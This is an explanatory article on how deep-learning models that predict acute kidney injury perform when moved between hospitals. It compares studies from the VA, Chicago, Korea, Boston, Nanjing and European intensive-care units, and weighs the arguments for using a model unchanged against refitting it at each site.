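# Transferring Deep-Learning Risk Models Between Hospital Systems: Effects of Patient Population and Baseline Kidney Function

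## How a hospital model predicts kidney injury

Many hospitals run software that uses a patient's electronic health record, which includes blood tests, drugs, diagnoses, procedures and vital signs, to estimate how likely the patient is to suffer a particular complication in the next hours or days. Developers build these risk models by fitting them to past records from one hospital or group of hospitals. A deep-learning model, which passes the data through many layers of adjustable numerical weights, can use far more of the record than an older risk score with a dozen inputs. What it learns depends on the ages, sex, other illnesses and kidney function of the patients in those records, and on the habits of the staff who ordered their tests. Both the patients and the habits differ at another health system, and researchers disagree about how much accuracy the model loses there and what the receiving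 hospital should do about the loss.

Researchers have tested the transfer of risk models between hospitals most directly on acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden fall in kidney function over hours or days. Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Michigan, reports that AKI affects 10 to 20% of hospital admissions and a third to two thirds of critically ill patients. More than one in ten patients with AKI die in hospital, and survivors have a higher risk of lasting kidney disease and heart disease. Researchers want to predict AKI because doctors could prevent a substantial share of cases if they acted early enough.

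### Creatinine, filtration and the delay between them

Kidneys clean the blood by pushing fluid through about two million tiny filters called glomeruli. A severe infection, a fall in blood pressure, a blocked urinary tract or a drug that is toxic to the kidneys can all reduce this flow. Bone (2026) points out in *Acute kidney injury* that several causes often act together. No bedside instrument measures filtration directly, so doctors measure serum creatinine, a waste product that muscle releases into the blood at a fairly steady rate and that the kidneys remove. When filtration falls, creatinine builds up.

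Creatinine builds up slowly after a kidney injury. In a man with 42 litres of body water whose muscles release 1 mg of creatinine a minute and whose kidneys clear 100 mL of fluid a minute, creatinine stays at 1.0 mg/dL, the level at which removal matches production. If his filtration suddenly halves, creatinine rises towards a new balance at 2.0 mg/dL, following the curve 2 − e^(−t/14), with t in hours. It reaches about 1.35 after six hours, 1.8 after a day and nearly 2.0 after two days. Wards commonly draw blood once a day, so the first abnormal result may arrive most of a day after the damage. In real patients, intravenous fluids dilute creatinine and illness reduces its production, and both effects lengthen the delay.

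When creatinine is steady, a laboratory can convert it into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the kidneys' filtering capacity calculated from creatinine, age and sex. The equation that American laboratories adopted after 2021 gives, for a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL,

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age.

For a woman with creatinine above 0.7 mg/dL, the equation uses 0.7 in place of 0.9 and multiplies the result by 1.012. It gives 86 mL per minute (scaled to a standard body size) for a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, and 64 for a woman of the same age and creatinine. She probably has less muscle and makes less creatinine, so the same blood result implies that her kidneys filter less.

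Chronic kidney disease (CKD) means lasting kidney damage or reduced function, commonly an eGFR below 60 for three months or more. That woman's eGFR is close to this threshold. CKD develops slowly and AKI suddenly, but they can occur in the same patient, and the same blood test is used to detect both.

### The KDIGO stages

Doctors judge whether creatinine has risen by comparing it with the patient's baseline, the value taken as their normal level before the illness. The current definition of acute kidney injury (AKI) depends heavily on this baseline. Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international body that writes guidelines for kidney care, set the criteria in 2012. A patient has AKI if they meet either the creatinine or the urine criterion for stage 1, and the worse of the two determines the stage.

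| Stage | Serum creatinine | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rise of 0.3 mg/dL or more within 48 hours, or to 1.5–1.9 times baseline within 7 days | Under 0.5 mL per kg of body weight per hour for 6–12 hours |
| 2 | 2.0–2.9 times baseline | Under 0.5 mL/kg per hour for 12 hours or more |
| 3 | 3 times baseline or more, or a level of 4.0 mg/dL or more, or the start of dialysis | Under 0.3 mL/kg per hour for 24 hours or more, or no urine for 12 hours |

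A patient with AKI is in stage 3 if their serum creatinine reaches 4.0 mg/dL. Cao's table of the criteria gives this as an increase of 4.0 mg/dL, and labelling records from that wording would put some stage 3 patients in a lower stage.

Suppose a 60-year-old man with a baseline creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL is admitted with pneumonia and has his blood tested at six each morning. His creatinine is 1.0 on Monday, 1.1 on Tuesday and 1.4 on Wednesday. Wednesday's value is less than 1.5 times his baseline, but it is 0.4 higher than Monday's, within 48 hours, so he has stage 1 AKI. He reaches stage 2 on Thursday, at 2.1, and stage 3 on Friday, at 3.2. If he had started dialysis on Thursday, he would have been stage 3 that day whatever his creatinine. He met the fixed 0.3 rule a day before he met the ratio rule. The higher the baseline, the smaller the percentage rise needed to meet the 0.3 rule, from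 50% at a baseline of 0.6 to 12% at 2.5.

Model builders have mostly ignored the urine-output criterion for AKI because nurses outside intensive care have historically charted urine sparsely and inconsistently. All eleven published models that Cao tabulates define AKI by creatinine, and a couple also use dialysis records. As a result, a patient who has nearly stopped passing urine but whose creatinine has not yet risen is labeled as not having AKI in the training data. Cao also tested urine output as a predictor, using five years of Michigan inpatients, and found that it barely improved a model that already had the rest of the record.

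KDIGO is revising the criteria. In 2026 it released a draft guideline, which it describes as the first major update since 2012, and KDIGO (2026) extended the public review to May 11. Under the draft definition, which KDIGO (2026) included in a feedback form for reviewers, AKI would cover "abnormalities of kidney function or structure" that arise within seven days, so biomarkers of tissue damage could count alongside creatinine. The draft also suggests cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle, for patients in whom creatinine is less accurate, and it sets an order of preference for choosing an adult's baseline. In October 2026 KDIGO still described the guideline as forthcoming, so the 2012 criteria stand. If the draft goes through in this form, hospitals that adopt it will count a somewhat different set of patients from those existing models were trained on.

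### A new risk every six hours

Cao sorts earlier AKI models by when they make predictions. Some teams started from the time of injury, went back 12, 24 or 48 hours in the record, and measured how well a model could identify the patients about to fall ill. A ward can't use a model in that form, because it doesn't know in advance when an injury will happen. Other teams predicted once, at a fixed point. Cronin and colleagues, using records from 116 veterans' hospitals, made a single forecast 48 hours after admission for the week that followed. A doctor can act on that, but the score from day two doesn't change if the patient gets worse on day six. A continuous model avoids this problem by recalculating the risk throughout the stay. Koyner's group at the University of Chicago published one in 2018 that ran every 12 hours.

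The best-known continuous model came a year later from DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence sister company, working with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans. The team trained and tested it on the records of 703,782 adult patients from 172 inpatient and 1,062 outpatient sites. Every six hours, the model estimates the probability that a patient will develop AKI in the next 48 hours, the prediction window.

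The DeepMind team first turned each patient's record, including outpatient visits, into a sequence of six-hour blocks, four to a day, plus a fifth for entries that had a date but no time. Each block holds whatever staff recorded in it, drawn from thousands of possible features such as a potassium result, a prescription or a diagnosis code. Most features are missing from any one block because staff don't order every test every six hours. The model can also receive a summary of the previous 48 hours and another of the patient's longer history, going back six months or five years.

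An embedding network then compresses each block into a much shorter list of numbers. During training, the team penalised the size of the network's weights. This drives many of them to zero, so the network drops unhelpful features.

The short lists go, in order, into a recurrent neural network. A recurrent network keeps a running state, a set of numbers that stands for everything so far, and updates it at each step from the old state and the new block:

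state(t) = f(state(t−1), block(t)).

DeepMind used a recurrent network with gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps and how much it replaces using the new block of data. A high creatinine result can therefore still influence the state months later if the network learned in training to retain it. A final layer converts the state into a probability of kidney injury.

The model learns how state relates to risk during training. The researchers used later creatinine results to label each past six-hour step by whether AKI followed within 48 hours. An error measure rises when the model gives a low probability before an AKI or a high probability when none follows, and an algorithm makes small changes to the weights to reduce that error over millions of steps. In the pneumonia case, AKI begins with the blood drawn at six on Wednesday morning, so the eight predictions from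 six on Monday morning to midnight at the end of Tuesday are all labelled "yes". Monday's and Tuesday's creatinine are close to normal, so the model has to rely on something else to predict well at those steps, perhaps a falling blood pressure, an antibiotic known to harm kidneys, or a long record of borderline results.

The team trained the network to predict future blood-test values as well as the risk of acute kidney injury (AKI), which gives it more to learn from than a yes-or-no label for AKI alone. Each prediction can also come with a measure of confidence and a list of the features that influenced it most.

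A network's raw outputs rarely match real frequencies, so the team adjusted them with isotonic regression. This method sorts predictions from low to high and fits a non-decreasing step function that maps each raw score to the share of patients with that score who went on to have AKI. The team fitted the function only to data from veterans. A hospital with a different rate of AKI, or one whose patients reach the same score for other reasons, would need a different function.

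### Measuring how good the prediction is

Ten hypothetical patients can illustrate the four measures that recur in arguments about transferring models between hospitals. A model gives the patients risks of 60, 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5%, and those at 60% and 30% later develop AKI.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. Two patients who have the event and eight who do not make sixteen pairs. Of the two who have the event, the one at 60% ranks above all eight of the others, and the one at 30% ranks above seven, all except the one at 40%. The model ranks fifteen of the sixteen pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

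Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Among patients given a 20% risk, about a fifth should have the event. Ten patients are too few to check each risk group separately, but their predicted risks add up to 2.0 expected cases, which matches the two that occurred.

Ward staff see a model's alerts, not its AUROC. The software sends an alert when a patient's predicted risk exceeds a set threshold. At a threshold of 25%, the model flags three of the ten patients, and two of them develop AKI. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are followed by the event, is therefore two out of three. At a threshold of 50%, the model sends only one alert, which is correct, so the PPV rises to 100%, but the model misses one of the two cases.

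Suppose the model is used at another hospital, where it gives otherwise identical patients exactly half the risk. The AUROC is still 0.94 because the order of the patients hasn't changed. But the predicted risks now add up to one expected case when two occur, and at the 25% threshold the software flags only the first patient, now at 30%, and misses the second, now at 15%. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would not notice the problem. A model can also have a high AUROC but produce too many false alerts. Among the three deep-learning models in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026), the one with the highest AUROC produced the worst alert burden.

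### What the veterans' model achieved

The DeepMind network predicted AKI of any stage within 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.921. According to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?*, the AUROC fell from 0.934 for a 24-hour window to 0.914 for a 72-hour window. It was higher for more severe AKI, and the best algorithms the team tried reached 0.957 for stage 2 or worse and 0.980 for stage 3. Most earlier models that Cao compares scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for AKI of any stage. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since a model tested every six hours is scored on a different mix of easy and hard cases than a model tested once per stay.

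The team set the alert threshold so that the model gave two false alerts for every true one, a PPV of about 33%. At that setting it predicted 55.8% of all inpatient AKI episodes and 90.2% of those that went on to need dialysis. Of the false alerts, 49% came during admissions that did include an AKI, but the model had alerted too early or too late. Doctors might tolerate an early alert, but a late one is useless as a forecast.

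All of these numbers are for veterans. Cao reports that the VA population behind the model was 94% male, which leaves roughly 42,000 women among the 703,782 patients. That is a large group by the standards of most medical studies, but errors on men still count for about fifteen times as much in total during training. The VA also treats many of its patients for years, in clinics as well as wards, so the five-year history that the network can use is often available. A hospital that first sees most of its patients in the emergency department cannot supply that history.

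By 2022, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had still not put the model into use. When DeepMind announced it in July 2019, *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness* (Suleyman and King, 2019) described the head start as something doctors could have "in the future", and the VA likewise presented it as a finding that could help them. DeepMind already had a phone app, Streams, that sent kidney alerts to staff in several British hospitals, but it used a fixed formula written by National Health Service doctors and no artificial intelligence (Fortune, 2019). The model's main influence has been on methods. *Use of deep learning to develop continuous-risk models for adverse event prediction* (Tomašev, Baur and colleagues, 2021) turned the work into a general procedure that other teams can follow for other complications.

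Outsiders could reuse little more than the method for building the 2019 network. The veterans' records are not public, and DeepMind did not release the experimental code, which relies on its proprietary software. Because other hospitals could not simply install the network and test it, the best-known test of its transfer, at the University of Michigan, used a rebuilt version.

### External validation and three views of transfer

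The DeepMind team drew both its training and test patients from the VA, so the 0.921 is an internal result. External validation, which means testing a model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data, is uncommon for AKI models. Most of the studies in Cao's comparison used a single hospital and reported only internal results.

Cao observes that performance often drops when someone does test a model on outside patients, and two of the tabulated studies indicate how much. Demirjian and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic predicted AKI of stage 2 or worse in the three days after heart surgery, with an AUROC of 0.876 on their own patients and 0.860 elsewhere. For predicting dialysis, the drop was larger, from 0.916 to 0.879. Mohamadlou and colleagues trained their model on patients at Stanford and tested it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston.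 Its AUROC for predictions 24 hours ahead fell from 0.795 to 0.760, but for predictions 12 hours ahead it was higher in Boston than at Stanford, 0.826 against 0.800. The losses are therefore modest and not uniform. However, AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and the ten-patient example shows how much can go wrong even when the ranking is intact.

People who build and buy these models disagree about how to use them at a new hospital. Some think a model fitted to enough patients has learned the general course of the disease, so a new hospital should use it unchanged, as a transported model. Others think each hospital's patients and records differ enough to require a refitted model, which has the same design but is trained again on local data. A third group wants developers to train on many hospitals from the start, so that the training data include this variety. Recalibration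 is a compromise between transporting and refitting a model. It adjusts the output probabilities to the local event rate, much as DeepMind's step function did for veterans, but does not change how the model uses its inputs.

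## The case for using a model unchanged at a new hospital

Supporters of using a model unchanged argue that kidneys work and fail in the same way in Chicago and Seoul, and that creatinine rises in the same way after an injury. If a model relies on blood tests, pulse and blood pressure, its inputs mean the same thing everywhere, and most researchers define acute kidney injury (AKI) by the same international standard. If the link between those inputs and AKI comes from human physiology, developers need to train the model only once.

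A model can work unchanged at a new hospital if each patient there resembles some of the people in its training records, even if the average patient differs between the two hospitals. A training set of several hundred thousand people includes most combinations of age, illness and kidney function many times over. DeepMind's data were mostly male but still included tens of thousands of women.

Refitting also requires years of clean records, staff who can label and check them, and enough cases to learn from. In one suburban network near Chicago, 1.4% of admissions lead to AKI of stage 2 or worse. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 admissions a year would have about 70 cases, and a model that used dozens of inputs to fit them would learn many chance patterns. A developer who keeps one fixed model can test that version thoroughly, and the hospitals that share it can compare the mistakes it makes.

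### One Chicago model in three health systems

Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020) report the largest test that favours this view in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*. They cut the University of Chicago's 2018 model from 97 inputs to 59, trained it only on Chicago patients, and applied it to 495,971 admissions at six US hospitals in three health systems. The outside patients came from Loyola, a suburban referral hospital, and NorthShore, a network of four suburban hospitals. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. Its inputs are demographic details, vital signs and routine blood tests, recent trends in both, and some nursing records.

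Patients at the three sites differed considerably. African American patients accounted for half of admissions in Chicago, 23% at Loyola and 7% at NorthShore, where patients were also about eleven years older than in Chicago. AKI of stage 2 or worse developed in 3.4% of admissions in Chicago, 2.8% at Loyola and 1.4% at NorthShore. Yet the AUROC for predicting it within 48 hours was 0.86 in Chicago, 0.85 at Loyola and 0.86 at NorthShore. For stage 3, it was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.92. The AUROC was at least 0.80 in every subgroup examined at every site, including each band of admission creatinine.

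Churpek and colleagues suggest that the model transferred well because creatinine defines AKI and most of the inputs are physiological measurements. The one clear loss was in predicting AKI of any stage, where the AUROC was 0.72 in Chicago but 0.67 at Loyola and 0.69 at NorthShore. This loss fits their explanation. Harmless shifts in body fluid, and the way staff give intravenous fluids, can change creatinine enough to affect a stage 1 diagnosis without real kidney damage. Fluid practice varies between hospitals, so a label that depends on it should transfer worse. The exception is sizeable, because about five in six of the AKI patients at NorthShore never got past stage 1.

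Alerts also transferred less well than rankings. At a threshold of 5.7% risk, the model flagged 87% of the Chicago patients who went on to stage 2 or worse, and 27% of its alerts were correct. At the same threshold, it flagged 73% of such patients at Loyola, where 20% of alerts were correct, and 64% at NorthShore, where 15% were correct. At Chicago's detection rate, it would have flagged about 800 more of the 3,499 NorthShore patients who reached stage 2 or worse. NorthShore could lower the threshold to find them and accept more false alerts, but it would then no longer be using the model unchanged.

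Predicted risks matched observed rates at all three sites except among the highest-risk patients, who are the most likely to trigger alerts. The mismatch affected the top tenth of predictions at the Chicago site and the top fifth at the other two. All six hospitals are in the Chicago area, and the study excluded patients who arrived with a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL or more or had a diagnosis of advanced CKD. It therefore can't show how well the model would work in another country or in patients whose kidneys were already failing.

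### Transfers in Korea and in intensive care

Deep networks have far more adjustable weights than boosted trees, so they have more room to learn the peculiarities of one hospital. In *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network would transfer too. They trained a recurrent network on 69,081 patients at Seoul National University Bundang Hospital and applied it to 72,352 patients at Seoul National University Hospital. Once a day, the network estimates the risk of AKI over the next seven days from 107 variables.

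The network's AUROC for AKI of any stage was 0.88 on other Bundang patients and 0.84 at the second hospital. For stage 2 or worse, it was 0.93 and 0.90. Boosted trees that the team trained on the same records fell from 0.86 to 0.82 for any stage and from 0.90 to 0.89 for stage 2 or worse. The network therefore lost slightly more on stage 2 or worse, but it still ranked patients better at both hospitals. The two hospitals are affiliated, which makes this an easier test than a move to an unaffiliated hospital. But they serve different regions and use different record systems, and patients at the second hospital were about half as likely to need intensive care.

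Kim and colleagues also trained a network to predict the creatinine value itself, and its accuracy fell more at the second hospital. For patients the first network had rated high-risk, the typical error three days ahead grew from about 0.24 to 0.30 mg/dL, which is as large as the rise that is enough for a stage 1 diagnosis. The team considered a single model for very broad populations too costly to build and instead refitted its networks on a tenth of the second hospital's patients.

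The best recent evidence for unchanged use comes from intensive care, where staff measure patients often and record urine output. Alfieri, Zappalà and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model*, trained boosted trees on 15,199 stays in Boston and Amsterdam. Every hour, their model estimates the risk of stage 2 or worse acute kidney injury in the next 24 hours. Its AUROC on other patients from the training hospitals was 0.885 in Boston and 0.950 in Amsterdam. Without retraining, it reached 0.911 on 35,960 stays in the eICU database, which covers intensive-care units across the United States, and 0.939 on 8,852 stays in Italy, both within the range of the Boston and Amsterdam results.

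The team then connected the model to the live record systems of three intensive-care units and followed 329 patients between May and October 2023. The AUROC was 0.960 in Turin, 0.869 in Lodi and 0.820 in Tarragona, Spain. Few AKI models have passed a live test on incoming patients, but this test was small. Only 49 patients developed the outcome, ten of them in Turin, and the 95% confidence interval for Tarragona was 0.73 to 0.92.

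The outcome also differed between the units. Seven of the ten Turin cases met KDIGO's creatinine criterion, while all 23 in Tarragona met the urine criterion. Several authors work for U-Care Medical, a Turin vendor. Because the training data already combined an American and a Dutch hospital, that mixture may explain some of the model's success, which is the argument for training on many hospitals.

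*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026) describes a boosted-tree model for intensive care with more typical results. The model's AUROC was 0.88 in development, 0.84 on data from a later period and 0.82 at other hospitals, according to the review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026).

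### A Korean network in Boston

Lee and colleagues, in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, provide evidence both for and against using a model unchanged. They developed their models on 83,085 admissions to the National Health Insurance Service Ilsan Hospital in Korea and held out a tenth for testing. They applied the models unchanged to 68,615 admissions at Chuncheon Sacred Heart Hospital, also in Korea, and to 5,623 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database MIMIC-III.

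They compared three deep networks with two simpler models. The deep networks were a recurrent network, like DeepMind's; a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the hourly data to detect patterns; and a transformer, which weighs every recorded measurement against the others. The simpler models were boosted trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. All five used the same 51 inputs: age, sex, body-mass index, vital signs and blood tests, with no drugs or diagnoses. These are close to the purely physiological inputs that supporters of using a model unchanged would choose.

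The team trained each model at three horizons. A 72-hour model receives only data recorded at least 72 hours before AKI onset, while a 0-hour model receives everything up to onset. The table gives the AUROC at the shortest and longest horizons.

| Model | Ilsan (home), 0 h | Chuncheon, 0 h | Boston, 0 h | Ilsan (home), 72 h | Chuncheon, 72 h | Boston, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
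| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| Boosted trees | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.630 | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.620 |

The 0-hour results in Boston support using a model unchanged. When moved from Korean hospitals to an American intensive-care unit, the three networks scored between 0.956 and 0.963, at least as high as in Korea, while the simpler models fell to 0.686 and 0.630. Lee and colleagues conclude that deep networks transfer better because they learn how a patient's condition develops over time.

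A model at the 0-hour horizon gives no warning, however, and the team calls this horizon diagnostic. Because the inputs include blood tests up to the moment of onset, a network may be recognising a rise in creatinine that is already under way. At 72 hours, the recurrent network's AUROC fell from 0.928 at its home hospital to 0.631 in Chuncheon and 0.599 in Boston. With the alert threshold chosen at Ilsan, it flagged 96% of the Boston patients who developed AKI, but also 88% of those who didn't. Only 5.3% of its alerts were correct in a group where 4.9% of patients had AKI, so alerts for randomly chosen patients would have been correct almost as often.

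Results at the training hospital were also poor predictors of which model would perform best elsewhere. At Ilsan, all three networks beat both simpler models at every horizon. In Chuncheon, both simpler models beat all three networks at 72 hours. Boosted trees led more clearly, at 0.799, while logistic regression's lead over the transformer, 0.779 to 0.776, is too small to mean much. But neither simpler model scored above 0.69 in Boston at any horizon.

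The team's choice of patients makes the Boston results harder to interpret. Patients with AKI had to have at least 72 hours of data before onset and a stay of at least 96 hours, while other patients needed a stay of only 24 hours. This rule excluded the many intensive-care patients who develop AKI soon after they arrive. It left 273 cases, or 4.9% of the Boston group, far below the usual rate in intensive care. The remaining patients with AKI had also stayed much longer than most of the others, as the median stay in the Boston group was 1.6 days. A network that processes the whole sequence of measurements could therefore tell the groups apart by the length of the record, without learning anything about kidneys. That might account for some of the networks' advantage at 0 hours.

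### Simulated monitoring

Lee and colleagues then simulated a ward where software recalculates risk throughout a patient's stay. For each patient with AKI, they ran every model every 12 hours from 72 hours before onset until onset, and compared the scores with those of patients without AKI at matched points in their stays. A useful model should separate the two groups better as onset approaches. All five 0-hour models did so at all three hospitals. The 48-hour models clearly improved in only nine of the fifteen combinations of model and hospital, and the 72-hour models in only seven. In Boston, the AUROC of the 72-hour recurrent network fell from 0.738 three days before onset to 0.513 at onset.

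The 0-hour transformer was the steadiest model. Its AUROC rose from 0.806 three days before onset to 0.958 at onset in Ilsan, from 0.765 to 0.947 in Chuncheon and from 0.732 to 0.981 in Boston. The three-day figures are the fairer measure of forecasting, and the one for Boston is well below the model's headline AUROC of 0.962 there.

The simulation also reversed the order of the three networks. The convolutional network had the highest home AUROC, 0.961, but at a threshold of 50% it raised alerts for more than 98% of the patients who never developed AKI. Depending on the hospital, staff would have had to check between 18 and 564 alerts to find one true case. The transformer had the lowest home AUROC, 0.924, but produced only 1.5 to 2.4 alerts per true case. The shared threshold explains part of this gap. The best threshold for the convolutional network on the Ilsan data was 62%, so a sensible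 hospital would not run it at 50%.

Its raw scores still couldn't be used as probabilities, and the other models had the same problem to some degree. When the team fitted isotonic regression to each hospital's own data, the deep networks' Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome) fell by 76 to 94%. The correction helped at Ilsan as well as at the outside hospitals, so moving the models wasn't the only cause of the error.

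Some authors work for AITRICS, a Seoul vendor, which is a reason for caution about the more flattering comparisons. The team also split the Ilsan data by admission rather than by patient, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. This may have raised the scores at Ilsan a little and made the drop elsewhere look larger.

### Where transported models lost more

Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, sells a model that estimates the risk of hospital-acquired acute kidney injury (AKI). Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested it on 39,891 stays between August 2022 and January 2023. HealthITAnalytics, in *Epic Risk Model Moderately Successful at Predicting Acute Kidney Injury*, reports an AUROC of 0.76 for predictions 48 hours ahead, compared with 0.85 in the vendor's own validation. When the researchers scored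 each stay once, the AUROC was 0.77, compared with the vendor's 0.81. The median warning came 21.6 hours before stage 1 AKI, and the model was better at identifying low-risk patients than high-risk ones.

The Epic study isn't a clean test of unchanged use. Mass General Brigham, in *Commercial AI Tool Moderately Successful at Predicting Hospitalization-Related Kidney Injury*, states that the researchers first trained the model on the group's own data. If so, the model fell short of the vendor's figures even with local training, and the study doesn't show how it would have performed without that training.

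A model's AUROC can also rise at a new hospital. Tang and colleagues (2026) built a network with recurrent and convolutional layers that predicts AKI in intensive care 48 hours ahead. Bakhit and colleagues report that its AUROC was 0.720 on the team's own patients, 0.577 on the American eICU database and 0.798 at a Chinese hospital. The eICU result is not much better than chance, and neither outside result would have been a good guide to the other.

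The eICU result is hard to turn into a general rule about transfer, because Alfieri and colleagues reached 0.911 on patients from the same database. Their task was easier in some respects. They predicted only stage 2 or worse, which models usually distinguish better than mild AKI, and looked 24 hours ahead instead of 48. Their model also received hourly urine output, which is part of the KDIGO definition. The size of the loss clearly depends on the model and the task as well as on the hospital.

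Among models that estimate the risk of AKI in the next 24 hours, DeepAKI had the largest fall in AUROC between countries. In *Development and validation of a deep interpretable network*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained this convolutional network for intensive care on 17,988 patients in Boston. It makes a new estimate every six hours. Its AUROC was 0.799 on other Boston patients, 0.763 on a sample from eICU and 0.676 at Zhongda Hospital in Nanjing, China. Three other kinds of model trained on the same data fell to between 0.654 and 0.660 in Nanjing, so the problem wasn't specific to the network's design.

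The fall in AUROC led to many more false alerts for each true one. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that the model caught 75% of the six-hour steps that were followed by AKI. At that threshold, there were about 1.5 false alerts for every true one in Boston, 2.3 in the eICU sample and 5.8 in Nanjing. Among patients who never developed AKI, only 7.9% in Nanjing had no false alerts, compared with 42% in Boston. Longer stays explain some of that gap. The median stay was 7.1 days in Nanjing and 2.3 in Boston, so the model made about twenty predictions per patient in Nanjing and about six in Boston, and each prediction could produce a false alert.

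Yang's team blames differences in patients, record software and staff habits. Only 3.5% of the Nanjing patients had a recorded diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, compared with about 12% in Boston. The true gap may be smaller, because the Nanjing records didn't use the same diagnosis codes, so the team had to search for illnesses in Chinese text and probably missed some.

Before a hospital can run a model unchanged, someone has to match the model's inputs to the local records in this way, and sometimes the records lack an input. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, some of the inputs were missing from MIMIC-IV, so the researchers had to retrain the model on the inputs that both sites recorded before testing it on 40,960 American patients.

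DeepAKI's inputs also included 34 flags that record whether staff had taken each measurement. In Boston, whether anyone had charted a patient's urine output was one of the most informative inputs. Nurses in Nanjing charted urine almost every hour, so the flag hardly varied there and didn't help predict risk. When the team removed all 34 flags and retrained the network, its AUROC in Nanjing rose from 0.676 to 0.692, but it fell in the American hospitals, from 0.799 to 0.787 in Boston and from 0.763 to 0.748 in the eICU sample. The gain in Nanjing closed only about an eighth of the original gap with Boston.

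## The case for refitting at every hospital

Supporters of refitting think much of what a hospital model learns is specific to that hospital, like DeepAKI's urine flag, which was informative in Boston and useless in Nanjing. The model learns how kidneys fail, which is the same at every hospital, along with how local staff test, treat and record patients, which varies. On this view, a hospital should expect to retrain any acquired model on its own records and check it again as those records change.

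### Disease and habit in the same record

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023), Lasko, Strobl and Stead, who build such models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, give the fullest argument for refitting at every hospital. They point out that even Homer Warner's 1961 model, the first to link symptoms to disease by probability, failed on data from elsewhere.

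In one argument for refitting, disease is a chain in which causes lead to a core problem, which leads to effects. In acute kidney injury (AKI), a cause might be low blood pressure, the core problem damaged kidney tissue, and an effect a fall in filtration. Some causes are more common in some places than others, but they lead to the same problems and effects everywhere. Hospitals record only observations of this chain, such as a creatinine result, a drug order or a billing code, and staff decide what to measure, when and how. A doctor who suspects kidney trouble may order a second creatinine test in the evening, so the time of the test is informative even before the result comes back, but not at a hospital that tests everyone in the evening.

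A model estimates P(Y | O), the probability of an outcome Y given the observations O. The hospital affects O in ways unrelated to the disease, so the estimate is reliable only for hospitals like those that supplied the data. The probability given the true causes C and effects E, P(Y | C, E), would hold anywhere, but nobody observes C and E directly.

Lasko and colleagues think that deleting every input that depends on local habits could ruin a model, because almost everything in a medical record depends on local practice to some degree. They also don't consider it cheating for a model to use such patterns, since a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. The DeepAKI results fit their warning on a small scale, since removing the model's measurement flags helped in Nanjing but did harm in Boston.

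They would rather split the model in two. A "Process Model", which each hospital trains on its own data, would estimate the patient's true condition from the local record. A "Disease Model", which all hospitals share, would turn that condition into a prediction. Their best example comes from eye scans, where De Fauw and colleagues built one network to label the tissue layers and another to recommend whether to refer the patient. The system made errors on 5.5% of scans from the original type of scanner and 46% of those from a different type. When the team retrained only the labelling network on the new scanner's images, the error rate fell to 3%. Specialists can label retinal layers by hand, but they have no equivalent way to label the hidden state of a kidney in thousands of ward records.

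Retraining the whole model is simpler, and Lasko and colleagues accept that it can work well. But they object that it leaves knowledge about the disease mixed with knowledge about one hospital's routines, so hospitals can't share the knowledge that applies everywhere.

The paper by Lasko and colleagues is an argument and contains no new data. It also lists developer errors that can make a model fail, such as fitting chance patterns or letting information from after the diagnosis leak into the training records. They know of no experiment that has measured how much of the usual loss in performance comes from such errors rather than from real differences between hospitals. If errors cause most of it, refitting would hide problems that developers ought to fix once, in the original model.

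### Measurement habits in intensive care

Pike (2026) came close to testing the part about habits directly in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. The models in this study predict death in hospital, not AKI, using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The first model used the latest measurements, the second added trends over the 48 hours, and the third also added how often and when staff took each measurement. Pike trained all three on data from 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital.

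On 21,682 later patients at the same hospital, trends raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870, and measurement patterns raised it to 0.876. On 43,878 patients at 204 other American hospitals, trends raised it from 0.790 to 0.819, and measurement patterns left it at 0.818. When Pike gave every outside hospital equal weight, the measurement patterns made predictions slightly worse, but they helped again when Pike trained the models on those hospitals' records.

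Measurement habits therefore carried information that didn't transfer to other hospitals. But they added only about 0.005 to AUROC where the model was trained, while the trends, which describe the patient's body, added nearly 0.03 at the outside hospitals. Most of what this model had learned did transfer. Refitting matters more for a model that relies heavily on records of what staff did.

### A Kansas model at five other health systems

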